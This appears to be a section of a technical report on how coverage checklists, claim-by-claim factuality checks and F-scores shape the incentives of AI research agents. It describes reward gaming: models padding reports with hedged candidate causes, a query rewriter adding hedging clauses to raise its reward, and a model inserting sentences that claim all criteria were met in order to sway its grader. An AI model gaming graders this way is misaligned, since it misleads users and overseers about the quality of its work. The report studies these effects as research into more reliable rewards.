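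The evidence doesn't support a general claim that coverage training makes answers worse, because results varied by domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models compare answers without a checklist. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In writing tasks, where people often want a longer, fuller answer, both preferred the trained model almost every time. In general dialogue, they preferred it in 76% and 55% of pairs. In science, one judge nearly always chose the trained model and the other usually chose the untrained one.

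### Training runs for research agents

Padding could be less of a problem in research agents' reports than in medical advice, because readers expect reports to be long and find padding less annoying. It could also be more of a problem, because a long report has more room for weak candidates. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters and rewarded its finished reports only for coverage. On held-out questions from the same source as the training data, the agent scored 70.6 out of 100 for coverage, compared with 59.3 for a version trained only to imitate examples.

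Scores also improved on DeepResearchBench, a separate test of report quality. Readability rose from 41.8 for the imitating version to 46.7 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning, and depth rose from 34.6 to 44.7. This suggests that coverage training need not ruin a report, and it fits the mixed results from dialogue and writing. But the main results don't include a count of false or unneeded claims, so the agent's precision could have risen or fallen.

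The same work shows how a checklist can shape the search as well as the report. The agent was rewarded for its report and for each search or page visit that found new support for a criterion. The training method compares each step with the average step in the group, so a step that earns no reward counts as below average. Suppose the agent investigating the outage checks the maintenance records and finds that no cable was cut. If the cable isn't on the checklist, this useful check earns nothing, and that part of the reward discourages the agent from repeating it. An agent trained this way has a reason to look for evidence for likely checklist items, and less reason to rule out its own guesses.

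Coverage is also becoming a way to rank finished products. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 144 research questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question. Of the 16 agents tested, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, at 57.04%. The scoring rule doesn't deduct points for extra claims, so developers who want to rank higher have a reason to make reports broader.

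The design limits how much a report can gain by merely naming subjects, because each criterion requires the report to cover a relationship between two subjects, and a partly satisfied criterion counts as unsatisfied. Huang and colleagues chose to measure coverage because, as they correctly argue, checks of individual facts cannot penalize what a report leaves out. But a coverage score is best read alongside a factual one, since a careful report and one that surrounds the same findings with a hundred doubtful claims could both score 57%.

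### Surplus answers on DeepSearchQA

Extra candidate answers are easier to count when the right answer is a fixed list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 such questions, though some have only one correct answer. One question asks for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers researched each question independently to check the official answer.

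A language model compares the items that an agent submits with the official list, and each response falls into one of four classes:

- fully correct, when the response contains every right item and nothing else;
- fully incorrect, when it contains no right item;
- partially correct, when it contains some of the right items but not all, with or without wrong ones;
- correct with extraneous answers, when it contains every right item and at least one wrong one.

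Gupta and colleagues call this last outcome hedging. In one of their examples, an agent gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney". In another, an agent names both Brazil and Italy as winners of the 1994 World Cup, although Italy lost the final.

The table gives the results from January 2026. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of the responses that contained every right item also contained wrong ones.

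| System | Fully correct | Fully incorrect | Correct with extras | Extras among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 15% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 21% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 24.2% | 7.8% | 16% |
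| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 45.3% | 5.9% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 50.7% | 4.2% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 64.3% | 2.9% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 71.0% | 1.9% | 13% |

The published rate counts a response as having surplus answers only if it also contains every correct item. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, has the lowest rate, at 1.9%, but it found every correct item on fewer than 15% of the questions. Among those complete responses, 13% had extras, the same share as for Gemini's research agent. The share was highest for o3 Deep Research, at about one in five. Otherwise there is no clear trend from strong systems to weak ones, or from research agents to ordinary models.

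Some long lists also fall outside the class. Suppose the official answer has ten countries and an agent names thirty, including nine of the ten. That response counts as partially correct, as does a cautious one that names only nine countries, all correct. About 24% of o3 Deep Research's responses were partially correct, and the rates don't show how many of those contained wrong items.

The benchmark may also count answers as "hedging" when the agent wasn't hedging, because the grader checks which items are in the response and ignores how confidently the agent presents them. "Canberra or Sydney" does look like an attempt to cover two possibilities, but an agent that includes Pluto among the planets, another of the examples, may simply have misclassified it. In one failure that Gupta and colleagues describe, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those the question had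 excluded. A model could make this filtering mistake without any attempt to raise recall.

The benchmark compares finished systems but not their base models, so it cannot link extra answers to a particular training reward. It does show that capable research agents often submit more answers than the evidence supports, even on questions with a definite answer.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In January, Gemini's research agent led on F1, the benchmark's main score, with 81.9. LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 93.1 in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page lists Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at 95.0 in July. Neither listing breaks the results down by class, and F1 alone doesn't show how common surplus answers still are. On questions with eight correct items, an agent that found all eight but added a wrong one every time would still average an F1 of 94.

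### Where training did and did not produce alternatives

The clearest case of a model learning to list hedged candidates comes from video search. *CoRe* (2026) trained a language model to rewrite search queries. The reward rose when the rewritten query matched videos users had clicked on and fell when it matched videos they had ignored. During a pilot, the model learned to add hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant.

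This worked because the system that scored the matches gave some credit for shared words. The clicked videos usually covered more of the possible meanings than the ignored ones, so adding meanings to a query raised the scores of the clicked videos and hardly changed the others. The system also cut off queries at a fixed length before scoring them, so any text past that point went unpenalized. Report grading has similar features: the scorer accepts a mention, the writer cannot see the target, and surplus text carries no penalty.

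The query-rewriting result resembles hedged enumeration more closely than the medical results do, because the added text consisted of candidates and the model learned to add them under the reward. However, nobody reads a rewritten query for information as they would a report, so naming several meanings can be useful when a user's request is ambiguous. The researchers treated the additions as a fault because they raised the reward without a matching improvement in search.

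In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) checked whether a model gave several candidate answers to a question after training, and found that it almost never did. They trained a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, to answer factual questions from a few supplied paragraphs. The reward for each answer was the probability that a judge model, also called SanSi, assigned to it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the trained model's answers to 3,000 test questions, using a separate label for responses that gave several different candidates, one of them right.

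Before training, 0.0% of answers received this label. After training, at most 0.7% did, or about 20 in 3,000, whichever version of the judge supplied the reward. The average answer grew from 2.6 words to between 3.6 and 5.5. With the best version of the judge, 17.5% of answers contained the correct answer plus extra words, up from 2.0% before training. The extra words were mostly harmless details, such as the year of a film, and the grader marked 95.6% of these answers as correct and 1.2% as hedged.

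Longer answers under a judge's reward are not always evidence of hedged enumeration. When the model was trained with the weakest version of the judge, its answers doubled in length and the share of correct ones barely changed (37.0% before training and 37.5% after), but it still didn't name alternatives.

This experiment is a weak test of coverage rewards for two reasons. An answer of five words has little room for alternatives, and the judge divides a fixed total of probability among the different answers. "Paris or Lyon" and plain "Paris" share that total, so adding a second guess can lower the reward. Under a coverage reward, the second guess would be another chance to earn credit. Gan and colleagues' result fits the view that listing depends on how the reward treats extra candidates, but confirming that would require the same experiment with a coverage reward and longer answers.

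### Signs of intent

The results so far come from finished text, which usually can't show whether a model lists candidates to please the grader. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an agent that reasoned its way to a list from one that made lucky guesses. Better evidence would be a model whose reasoning mentions the likely checklist while it decides what to include, or one that shortens its lists when told that wrong items lose points.

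*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports behaviour that seems more directly aimed at the judge. During reinforcement learning on checklists, a model increasingly added claims that its responses met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question required. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2% of questions, so the checklist could no longer separate good responses to those questions from bad ones. To measure how much the claims had inflated the scores, the researchers searched for responses containing typical phrases and told another model to regrade them, ignore such claims, and quote a supporting passage for each content criterion it marked as met.

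A sentence assuring the reader that all requirements have been met serves only to influence the grader. It is therefore stronger evidence of gaming than an extra cause hedged with "may", which could also come from real uncertainty, habit or thoroughness. It doesn't show that the model planned to game the reward, because GRPO makes such sentences more common whenever the responses containing them tend to score higher.

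## Scoring the truth of each claim in a report

A coverage reward ignores every sentence that matches no criterion. One remedy is to check all the statements in a report and reward the share that hold up. This share is the report's factual precision,

$$P = \frac{S}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of separate claims in the report and $S$ is the number that evidence supports. An outage report that makes 40 claims, 34 of them supported, has a factual precision of 85%. Each unsupported guess raises $C$ and leaves $S$ unchanged, so adding guesses should lower the score. In practice, that depends on what the scoring software does with the word "may".

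### How the method developed

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of claim-by-claim scoring that later methods build on. It splits each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each convey one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It then compares every fact with a chosen source and counts all facts equally.

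The researchers tested the method on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Human fact-checkers found support for 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into facts and another compares each fact with passages from Wikipedia. For each system, the best automatic variant came within two percentage points of the human average.

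Such averages hide many mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A ChatGPT-based checker scored 88 out of 100 at spotting individual unsupported facts in InstructGPT's biographies, but only 66 in PerplexityAI's, which are the closest to a research agent's reports. These mistakes matter in training because the reward depends on the verdicts for one report at a time.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits the text into claims, then rewrites each one to make sense on its own. In "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", for example, it would replace "The film" with the film's title. The model then discards claims it judges irrelevant, runs five searches for each remaining claim, and decides whether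 the results support it.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, objected that both methods try to check everything, including opinions, advice and personal anecdotes. SAFE also split some statements too finely. It turned one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, which quadrupled its weight in the score. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and shows the model the neighbouring sentences so that it can fill in names and dates as it extracts them. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

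### Agreement with people, and cost

Zhao and colleagues built a cheaper checker, BAFE. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim. They tested it against the two older methods on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access supplied the correct verdicts.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
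|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did badly mainly because it used only one Wikipedia page. SAFE did worse than BAFE despite running five times as many searches per claim. Many of those searches returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra results distracted the judge.

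The comparison did not include VeriScore, which needs about 60 model calls and searches, and roughly 100 seconds, for a typical response. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass. It was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, but it reproduced both the claim and the verdict in only 66% of cases. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

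These costs multiply in reinforcement learning. With 12,500 questions, about as many as in the medical training runs described earlier, and 16 responses per question, one pass through the data would cost around $13,400 at BAFE's price and nearly $99,000 at SAFE's. Research reports would probably cost more to score, because they are much longer than the biographies these prices are based on.

### What happens to "may have caused the outage"

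Suppose a report says, "A cut cable may have caused the outage," and no cable was cut. The model that splits the report into claims can do three things with this sentence:

- It can drop the hedge and extract "A cut cable caused the outage". The checker then counts a false claim that the report never made.
- It can keep the hedge and extract "A cut cable may have caused the outage". A checker that finds a web page about outages caused by cut cables may accept this as true.
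- It can decide that the sentence makes no verifiable claim and extract nothing. The guess then has no effect on the score.

The prompt that FActScore gives its splitting model has no rule for hedges, and none of its eight worked examples contains one. One example may encourage the model to drop qualifiers. Its source sentence says that an astronaut was the back-up pilot for a mission, but the sample answer includes the fact "He served as the Command Module Pilot." A model that imitates this could easily drop a "may". Min and colleagues told their human fact-checkers to read each fact alongside the original sentence, which would let them notice a missing hedge, but the automatic checker judges the extracted fact alone. SAFE has the same problem because, as Song and colleagues point out, it reuses FActScore's prompt with only a short task description added.

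VeriScore's prompt comes closest to leaving the guess out. It includes an instruction to exclude hypotheticals, with "would be" and the subjunctive as examples. The sample answer in one worked example omits a writer's speculation that basketball history "might have been different" if a player had changed teams. But the rule doesn't clearly cover "may have caused", which expresses doubt about a real event rather than describing an imaginary one, so some models would probably still extract the guess.

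The choice greatly changes the score of the twelve-candidate outage report. The table compares three reports, assuming that only the four required causes are true and that the checker correctly judges every unhedged claim. The first report names only the four most likely causes, of which three are true on average. The other two name all twelve.

| Treatment of hedges | Four likeliest, stated firmly | All twelve, hedged | Four stated firmly, eight hedged |
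|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75% | 33% | 33% |
| Kept, and accepted as true | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Hedged claims left out | 75% | no claims to score | 75% |

The long list scores worse than the short one only if the grader drops the hedges, but doing so also penalizes honest doubt. If the logs are lost and the remaining evidence doesn't show which of two causes was responsible, a report that concludes "the certificate or the database" scores 50%, the same as one that wrongly asserts that both were causes.

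A precision score that counts hedged claims as true is worse than no precision score, because the agent can raise its score by hedging causes it is sure of. If the score leaves hedged claims out, guesses carry no penalty. A developer who combined such a score with a coverage reward would still give the agent an incentive to list many hedged claims.

A better check would keep the hedge and look for evidence about this particular outage. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, tells the judge to preserve all of a claim's conditions and qualifications, to add no missing premises, and to say when the material is insufficient. Under those rules, a general article about cables shouldn't establish anything about the payment service. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) goes further by searching a report's cited documents for evidence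 on both sides. For one forecast about how developers will train models, it extracted 61 items that supported the claim and 77 that contradicted, weakened or restricted it. A similar search on the outage might find the maintenance record that rules out a cut cable.

Even with careful checking, a score that only records true or false can't distinguish an unlikely explanation from a likely one when both are hedged. Suppose the maintenance record doesn't exist and there is a one-in-eight chance that a cut cable caused the outage. The claim "a cut cable may have caused the outage" is still true, so it gets the same score as "the certificate may have caused the outage", where the chance is nine in ten.

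### Unsupported claims and useless ones

An unsupported claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, usually because the results didn't mention part of the claim or didn't confirm the connection between its parts. VeriScore labels all of these "unsupported". Min and colleagues took 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three.

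This affects research reports more than biographies, because a good report often draws a conclusion from several documents that no single page states. It is also the reason to check claims against evidence instead of the checklist. A real cause missing from the checklist then doesn't count as an error, unless the only proof is in a document that the checker can't retrieve.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a third verdict, "undecidable", for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, and gives them half the penalty of an unsupported claim. It first sorts the content of a response by type, and checks facts and claims but not questions or disclaimers. Its error score divides the total penalty by the square root of the number of checked claims, rather than by the number itself, so the score rises with length even if the share of errors stays the same. In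 the earlier example, where an answer grew from 20 claims with 2 errors to 60 claims with 6, this score would rise from 0.45 to 0.77, although the share of errors stayed at 10%.

Another weakness of the ordinary share is that irrelevant true claims can offset wrong guesses. If the report that firmly states all twelve causes adds twenty true sentences about the company's history and offices, the reader learns nothing more about the outage, but the report's precision rises from 4/12 to 24/32, or 75%. That is the same precision as the report that names only the four most likely causes.

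In the human version of FActScore, fact-checkers could label a fact irrelevant. The published figures show that these facts stayed in the denominator, so they lowered the score, which gave some protection against padding. PerplexityAI's search-based biographies had the highest share of irrelevant facts, at 14.8%, partly because the system copied search results that had little to do with the person. SAFE removes irrelevant claims before scoring, so they don't lower the score.

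Weighting claims equally is also a problem when the claims are relevant. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One gives an outdated population figure and the other names the wrong group. Each contains one false claim, but the second is plainly worse. They therefore weight claims by importance, and their scores correlated at 0.70 with human judgments. Ryu and colleagues use a stricter method, counting a claim only if it helps to answer the question.

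### Claim rewards in the Thomson model

Some developers now use claim checks in training as well as testing. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes a family of models that the publisher Thomson Reuters and its partners built from open models for research in law, tax and journalism. One training reward is for covering the items on an expert-written checklist, and others apply to a report's individual claims.

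A judge model reads each paragraph and, in a single call, finds the passages that make claims, rewrites them to stand alone and splits them. Every reward that needs claims reuses the same list, which saves money. For the factuality reward, the software fetches the documents that the paragraph cites, and a judge compares each claim with them. The claim then receives one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Credit |
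|---|---|
| Entailed: the cited documents fully support the claim | 1.0 |
| Partial: they support some of it | 0.5 |
| Uncited: the paragraph has no citation, or none that supports the claim | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant: the cited documents don't bear on the claim | 0.05 |
| Contradicting: they contradict the claim | 0 |

The uncited and irrelevant claims go through a second step before these credits become final. Any claim that follows from claims the judge has already verified receives full credit. This lets a report draw conclusions and mention a fact again without repeating the citation. The factuality reward is the average credit over all claims.

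A claim that earns less than the current average lowers it, so adding an uncited guess reduces the factuality reward even though the guess receives a little credit. If the outage report firmly states all twelve causes but has documents supporting only the four true ones, its factuality reward is (4 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.1)/12, or 0.40. The report with only the four most likely causes would average 0.78.

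Two further rewards address claims that are true but useless. A judge decides whether each claim is relevant to the question. It also labels each sentence as material, supporting or non-essential. A sentence is material if removing it would change the advice. The company's history would earn little credit from these rewards, even with perfect citations.

The treatment of hedges still matters. If the extraction step keeps "may", a lenient judge could decide that a verified statement about the service's cables implies that a cut cable may have caused the outage, and give the guess full credit. The overall score that Chen and colleagues use to test finished reports gives coverage a weight of about 40% and factuality 35%, in proportion to how often experts named each as the most important quality. An uncited claim receives no credit in that test. On these two parts alone, the short outage report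 would score 0.56 and the report asserting all twelve causes 0.52, so listing every cause would lower the score. If all twelve were hedged and the judges accepted every hedge, the long report would score 0.75.

The same test includes a check for contradictions, which most checklists lack. The software finds pairs of claims on similar topics, and a judge decides whether they conflict. Each conflict weighs five times as much as a consistent pair. This should catch a report that asserts both of the incompatible backup-server faults. It probably wouldn't catch the hedged versions, because saying that each fault "may" have happened isn't a contradiction. The check also counts for only about 5% of the overall score, and nearly every model tested scored 0.98 or higher on it.

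Chen and colleagues' results let us compare the large Thomson model with Qwen3.5-397B, the open model from which they started.

| Field | Factuality before | Factuality after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Tax | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Journalism | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Coverage rose by 5 to 12 points and factuality fell by 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues emphasize gains in factuality, such as from 0.71 to 0.83 in law, but those are relative to Snowdon, a version of Qwen that they had retrained to change its values and that scored worse. The small losses in the table suggest that a model can learn to cover more without becoming much less accurate. But the claim rewards may not be responsible, because the training had many other stages. The law test also had only 53 questions, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be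 due to chance.

### Requiring evidence for each criterion

A developer can also build the evidence check into the checklist. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CaRR, for search questions that have a short answer but take several steps. An invented example is "Where was the engineer born who designed the bridge that a ferry struck in 1987?" A language model turns the question into one criterion for each step: a ferry struck the bridge in 1987, the engineer designed the bridge, and the engineer was born in the city given as the answer.

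A response meets a criterion only if it passes three tests. It must name the people, places or things involved, such as the bridge and the engineer. The pages it cites must fully support the statement with those names filled in. The statement must also connect to the final answer through other supported statements. For example, if the agent's answer is a city, it gets no credit for a well-supported statement about a bridge unrelated to that city.

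A response earns 0.7 for a correct final answer and as much as 0.3 more for supported criteria. If the final answer is wrong, the response earns nothing, however many criteria it meets. After training with this reward, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 24.8% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a difficult search benchmark, compared with 18.9% after training only on whether the answer was right.

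In the outage example, these tests would stop a bare "may have" from earning credit, because a cited page would have to support the claim that the cable was the cause. In the earlier formula, they reduce $h$, the chance that a judge accepts a hedged match. But they don't penalize failed guesses, so an agent could still list all twelve causes with a citation for each and collect credit for those that pass. Zhang and colleagues evidently saw a similar risk with sources, since they count at most 20 cited pages to stop the agent from gaining by citing huge numbers. The rule that a wrong answer earns nothing is a stronger restraint, but a developer couldn't apply it to an open-ended report, which has no single answer.

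The citation reward in *DeepRubric* does penalize unsupported claims. Zhu and colleagues score every claim separately and average the results, and a factual claim that needs a citation but lacks one scores zero. Sentences that need no citation, such as transitions, summaries and steps in an argument, get full marks. Hedging could help the agent here too, because if the judge takes "a cut cable may have caused the outage" for a step in the report's reasoning, the guess gets full marks and raises the average.

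### One safe claim scores 100%

Better checking can't stop a report from scoring well on factual precision by saying very little. A report that says only "The payment service failed for three hours" is accurate but useless to someone who asked why. If precision were the whole reward, training would favour such reports over any that attempted an explanation and risked being wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, and advised others to publish the number of facts per response and the share of refusals with the score. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, which probably raised its precision, since the score covered only the ones it wrote.

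The effect changes how models rank. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results from SAFE in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, at 92.8%. On a combined score that also depends on how many supported facts a response contains, it scored 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. Chen and colleagues address this problem in another of Thomson's rewards, for questions about supplied documents. That reward rises with the number of claims the documents support, so a response can't score well with one or two easy claims, but each additional supported claim adds less.

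A precision score would favour short reports less if the claims in long reports were just as accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they are by asking GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words, keeping the rest of the request the same. In biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of subjects such as viruses and musical topics, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These declines are small, but if the number of facts in a biography rises in proportion to its length, the 500-word version contains almost nine times as many errors as the 100-word one.

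They then looked for the cause and found that early mistakes did not spread much. When they planted an error in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% compared with 90.8%). The amount of text already written made no difference either. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it used its most reliable knowledge first and less reliable details later.

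The experiment supports the earlier argument that a model must add worse candidates once it has used its best ones, but it only tested an ordinary request to write more, without any checklist or training. It is weaker evidence about research agents, which can search for new information when their own knowledge runs out. But in the medical training runs described earlier, the share of false claims hardly varied with the checklist score.

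## What an F-score does to the incentive to list

A coverage reward favors the longest list and a precision reward favors the shortest, so an obvious remedy is to reward both. Developers usually do this with an F-score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number. Its most common form, F1, gives them equal weight:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For a report on the payment outage, precision here means the share of named causes that are on the checklist.

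### Why the mean is harmonic

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Lecture slides for the textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* call it a conservative average. An ordinary average would be easy to exploit. Suppose one outage report lists 400 causes, including all four required ones, and another lists four causes, two of which are required. The first has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, which average 0.505. The second has 0.50 for both, so it scores lower. With F1, the second report still scores 0.50, but the first scores 0.02.

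At a given precision $P$, F1 is at most $2P/(1+P)$, which it reaches when recall is perfect. A report that names all twelve candidate causes has a precision of 0.33, so its F1 cannot exceed 0.50. The tram report with twenty causes, which earned the full coverage reward, has a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. The same limit applies with precision and recall swapped. A report that names one certain cause out of four has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.40, so F1 also discourages the single safe claim that a precision reward would favor.

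The penalty for a little surplus is mild, however, as in the earlier DeepSearchQA example of one wrong item added to eight right ones.

Developers who care more about missing findings than about wrong ones can use the general form, F-beta:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) explains that the F-score equals precision when beta is 0, is F1 when beta is 1, and approaches recall as beta grows. With perfect recall and a precision of 0.33, the score is 0.50 for a beta of 1, 0.71 for a beta of 2 and 0.83 for a beta of 3.

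### When another candidate is worth listing

To see what an F-score does to the incentive, it helps to write it in counts. Let $H$ be the number of hits (named causes that are on the checklist), $L$ the number of causes the report lists, and $M$ the number the checklist requires. Precision is $H/L$ and recall is $H/M$. Putting these into the formula gives the version that Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, use:

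$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)H}{\beta^2 M + L}$$

Unlike the coverage reward, this formula has the length of the list in its denominator. Now suppose the agent adds a candidate that has a chance $p$ of being on the checklist. The expected number of hits rises by $p$ and the list grows by one, so the score improves if

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)(H+p)}{\beta^2 M + L + 1} > \frac{(1+\beta^2)H}{\beta^2 M + L}$$

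Multiplying out and cancelling leaves $p(\beta^2 M + L) > H$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

So for F1, a candidate is worth adding only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved the corresponding result for classifiers, programs that decide which items belong to a category. A classifier with accurate probabilities gets the best F1 by accepting every item whose probability is at least half of that best score.

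The cut-off was zero under the coverage reward, but under F1 it can be anywhere up to 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1. Any candidate that is more likely than not to be on the checklist is therefore always worth listing.

The table applies this to the outage, where two causes each have a 0.9 chance of being required, two each have a 0.6 chance and eight each have a 0.125 chance. It assumes the judge credits every match.

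| Causes named | Expected hits | F1 | F-beta, beta = 2 | F-beta, beta = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Top four | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All twelve | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

With two causes named, F1 is 0.60 and the cut-off is 0.30, so the overloaded database and the disabled alarm are both worth adding. Adding them raises F1 to 0.75 and the cut-off to 0.375. The eight long shots all fall well below that cut-off, and adding even one would lower the expected score to 0.69, so the agent does best by stopping at four causes.

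With a beta of 2, the cut-off at four causes is 0.75/5, or 0.15. The agent should still stop there, though the long shots are just below the cut-off. With a beta of 3, the cut-off falls to 0.075 and the agent should list all twelve. The change happens at a beta of about 2.24. Because the formula squares beta, a developer who raises it a little to avoid missing findings can lead the agent to list every guess again.

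The rule ignores wording, so a cause adds one to the length of the list whether the report asserts or hedges it. If the judge credits only a fraction $h$ of hedged matches, $p$ becomes $p \times h$, and a hedged candidate is less worth listing. But this holds only if the grader also counts hedged candidates in the length of the list. If it leaves them out, as a claim checker might, but still credits their matches, a report with four firm causes and eight hedged ones has four hits on a list of four, for a perfect F1.

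### Average counts and average scores

The derivation puts average counts into the formula, whereas a training reward scores each report separately, so the model gains from a high average of the individual scores. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues define both the F-score of the expected counts, which the derivation uses, and the expected F-score, which matches the reward. Ye and colleagues proved that the two lead to nearly the same score on large test sets, but that result doesn't cover something as small as a single report.

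For the outage, the rule's cut-off matches the true one exactly. The checklist always has four causes, so once the agent has chosen how many to name, the denominator is fixed and only the hits vary. The two cut-offs can differ when the agent doesn't know how many causes the checklist requires. Suppose it is certain of one cause and gives a second a 45% chance. Naming only the first scores 1.00 if one cause is required and 0.67 if two are, for an average of 0.85. Naming both scores 0.67 if one is required and 1.00 if two are, for an average of 0.82. Naming only the first is therefore better, but an agent following the rule would name both, because the rule's cut-off is 0.41 and the true cut-off here is 0.5.

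Ye and colleagues measured how much such errors lower F1 in a simulation in which 5% of items belonged to the category. On sets of 100 items, with about five correct ones each, choosing the list with the highest expected F1 gave an average of 63.3 out of 100, compared with 60.7 for applying one fixed cut-off. On a set of 3,000 items, the gap was less than half a point. So the half-the-score rule is a good guide to the direction of the incentive but is less reliable for borderline candidates on a short checklist.

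GRPO complicates this because it divides by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose three of four reports name the same four causes, at least one of which matches, and the fourth report adds an unlikely cause to that list. The fourth report's adjusted score is −1.7 if the added cause is wrong and +1.7 if it is right. These values are the same for any beta, so training in this simplified case discourages every extra guess with less than an even chance of being right, including guesses that would raise the average score at a beta of 3. In real groups, reports differ in many other ways, and the size of each gain or loss matters too.

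### An agent that cannot tell good candidates from bad

The agent stops at four causes because it knows which four are most likely. Without that knowledge, F1 would encourage it to list every cause. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that gives every item the same probability gets the highest expected F1 by accepting all of them, however rare the correct items are.

Suppose the outage logs are lost and the agent considers all twelve causes equally likely. Four are required, so each has a 1/3 chance of being correct. Naming one cause gives an expected F1 of 0.13, naming four gives 0.33, and naming all twelve gives 0.50. In general, if a share $b$ of equally likely candidates is correct, naming them all scores $2b/(1+b)$. The cut-off is half that score, $b/(1+b)$, which is always less than each candidate's chance $b$ of being correct, so it never excludes any of them.

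The result doesn't depend on the guesses being good. If there were forty equally likely candidates, four of them required, naming four at random would score 0.10 on average and naming all forty would score 0.18. Both scores are poor, but GRPO compares reports only with each other, so the long list would win in the roughly 64% of cases where the four random picks match nothing and score zero. Adding another guess to a report with no hits also can't lower its F1, which is already zero. Some rewards make the first hit even more valuable. For example, the search-agent reward in *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 for an answer in the right format with no match and more than 0.6 for one with any match.

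Lipton and colleagues found the same behaviour when they built a system to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. They chose each term's cut-off to maximize the average F1 score across terms. For "Humans", which the system predicted well, the cut-off was 0.458. For "Platypus" it was 0.0002, and the system applied the tag to more than a third of all test articles. The average over thousands of terms hid this problem. A likely reason for it is that the researchers had compressed the word data to speed up training, which can erase the rare words that would identify an article about platypuses.

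An average over research questions could hide it in the same way. Each report's cut-off depends on its own F1, so the cut-off is high on questions the agent handles well and low on questions it finds hard. F1 therefore restrains listing least on the hard questions, where the agent has the most doubtful candidates to offer. A candidate with a 30% chance is worth adding to a report that scores 0.50 but not to one that scores 0.75.

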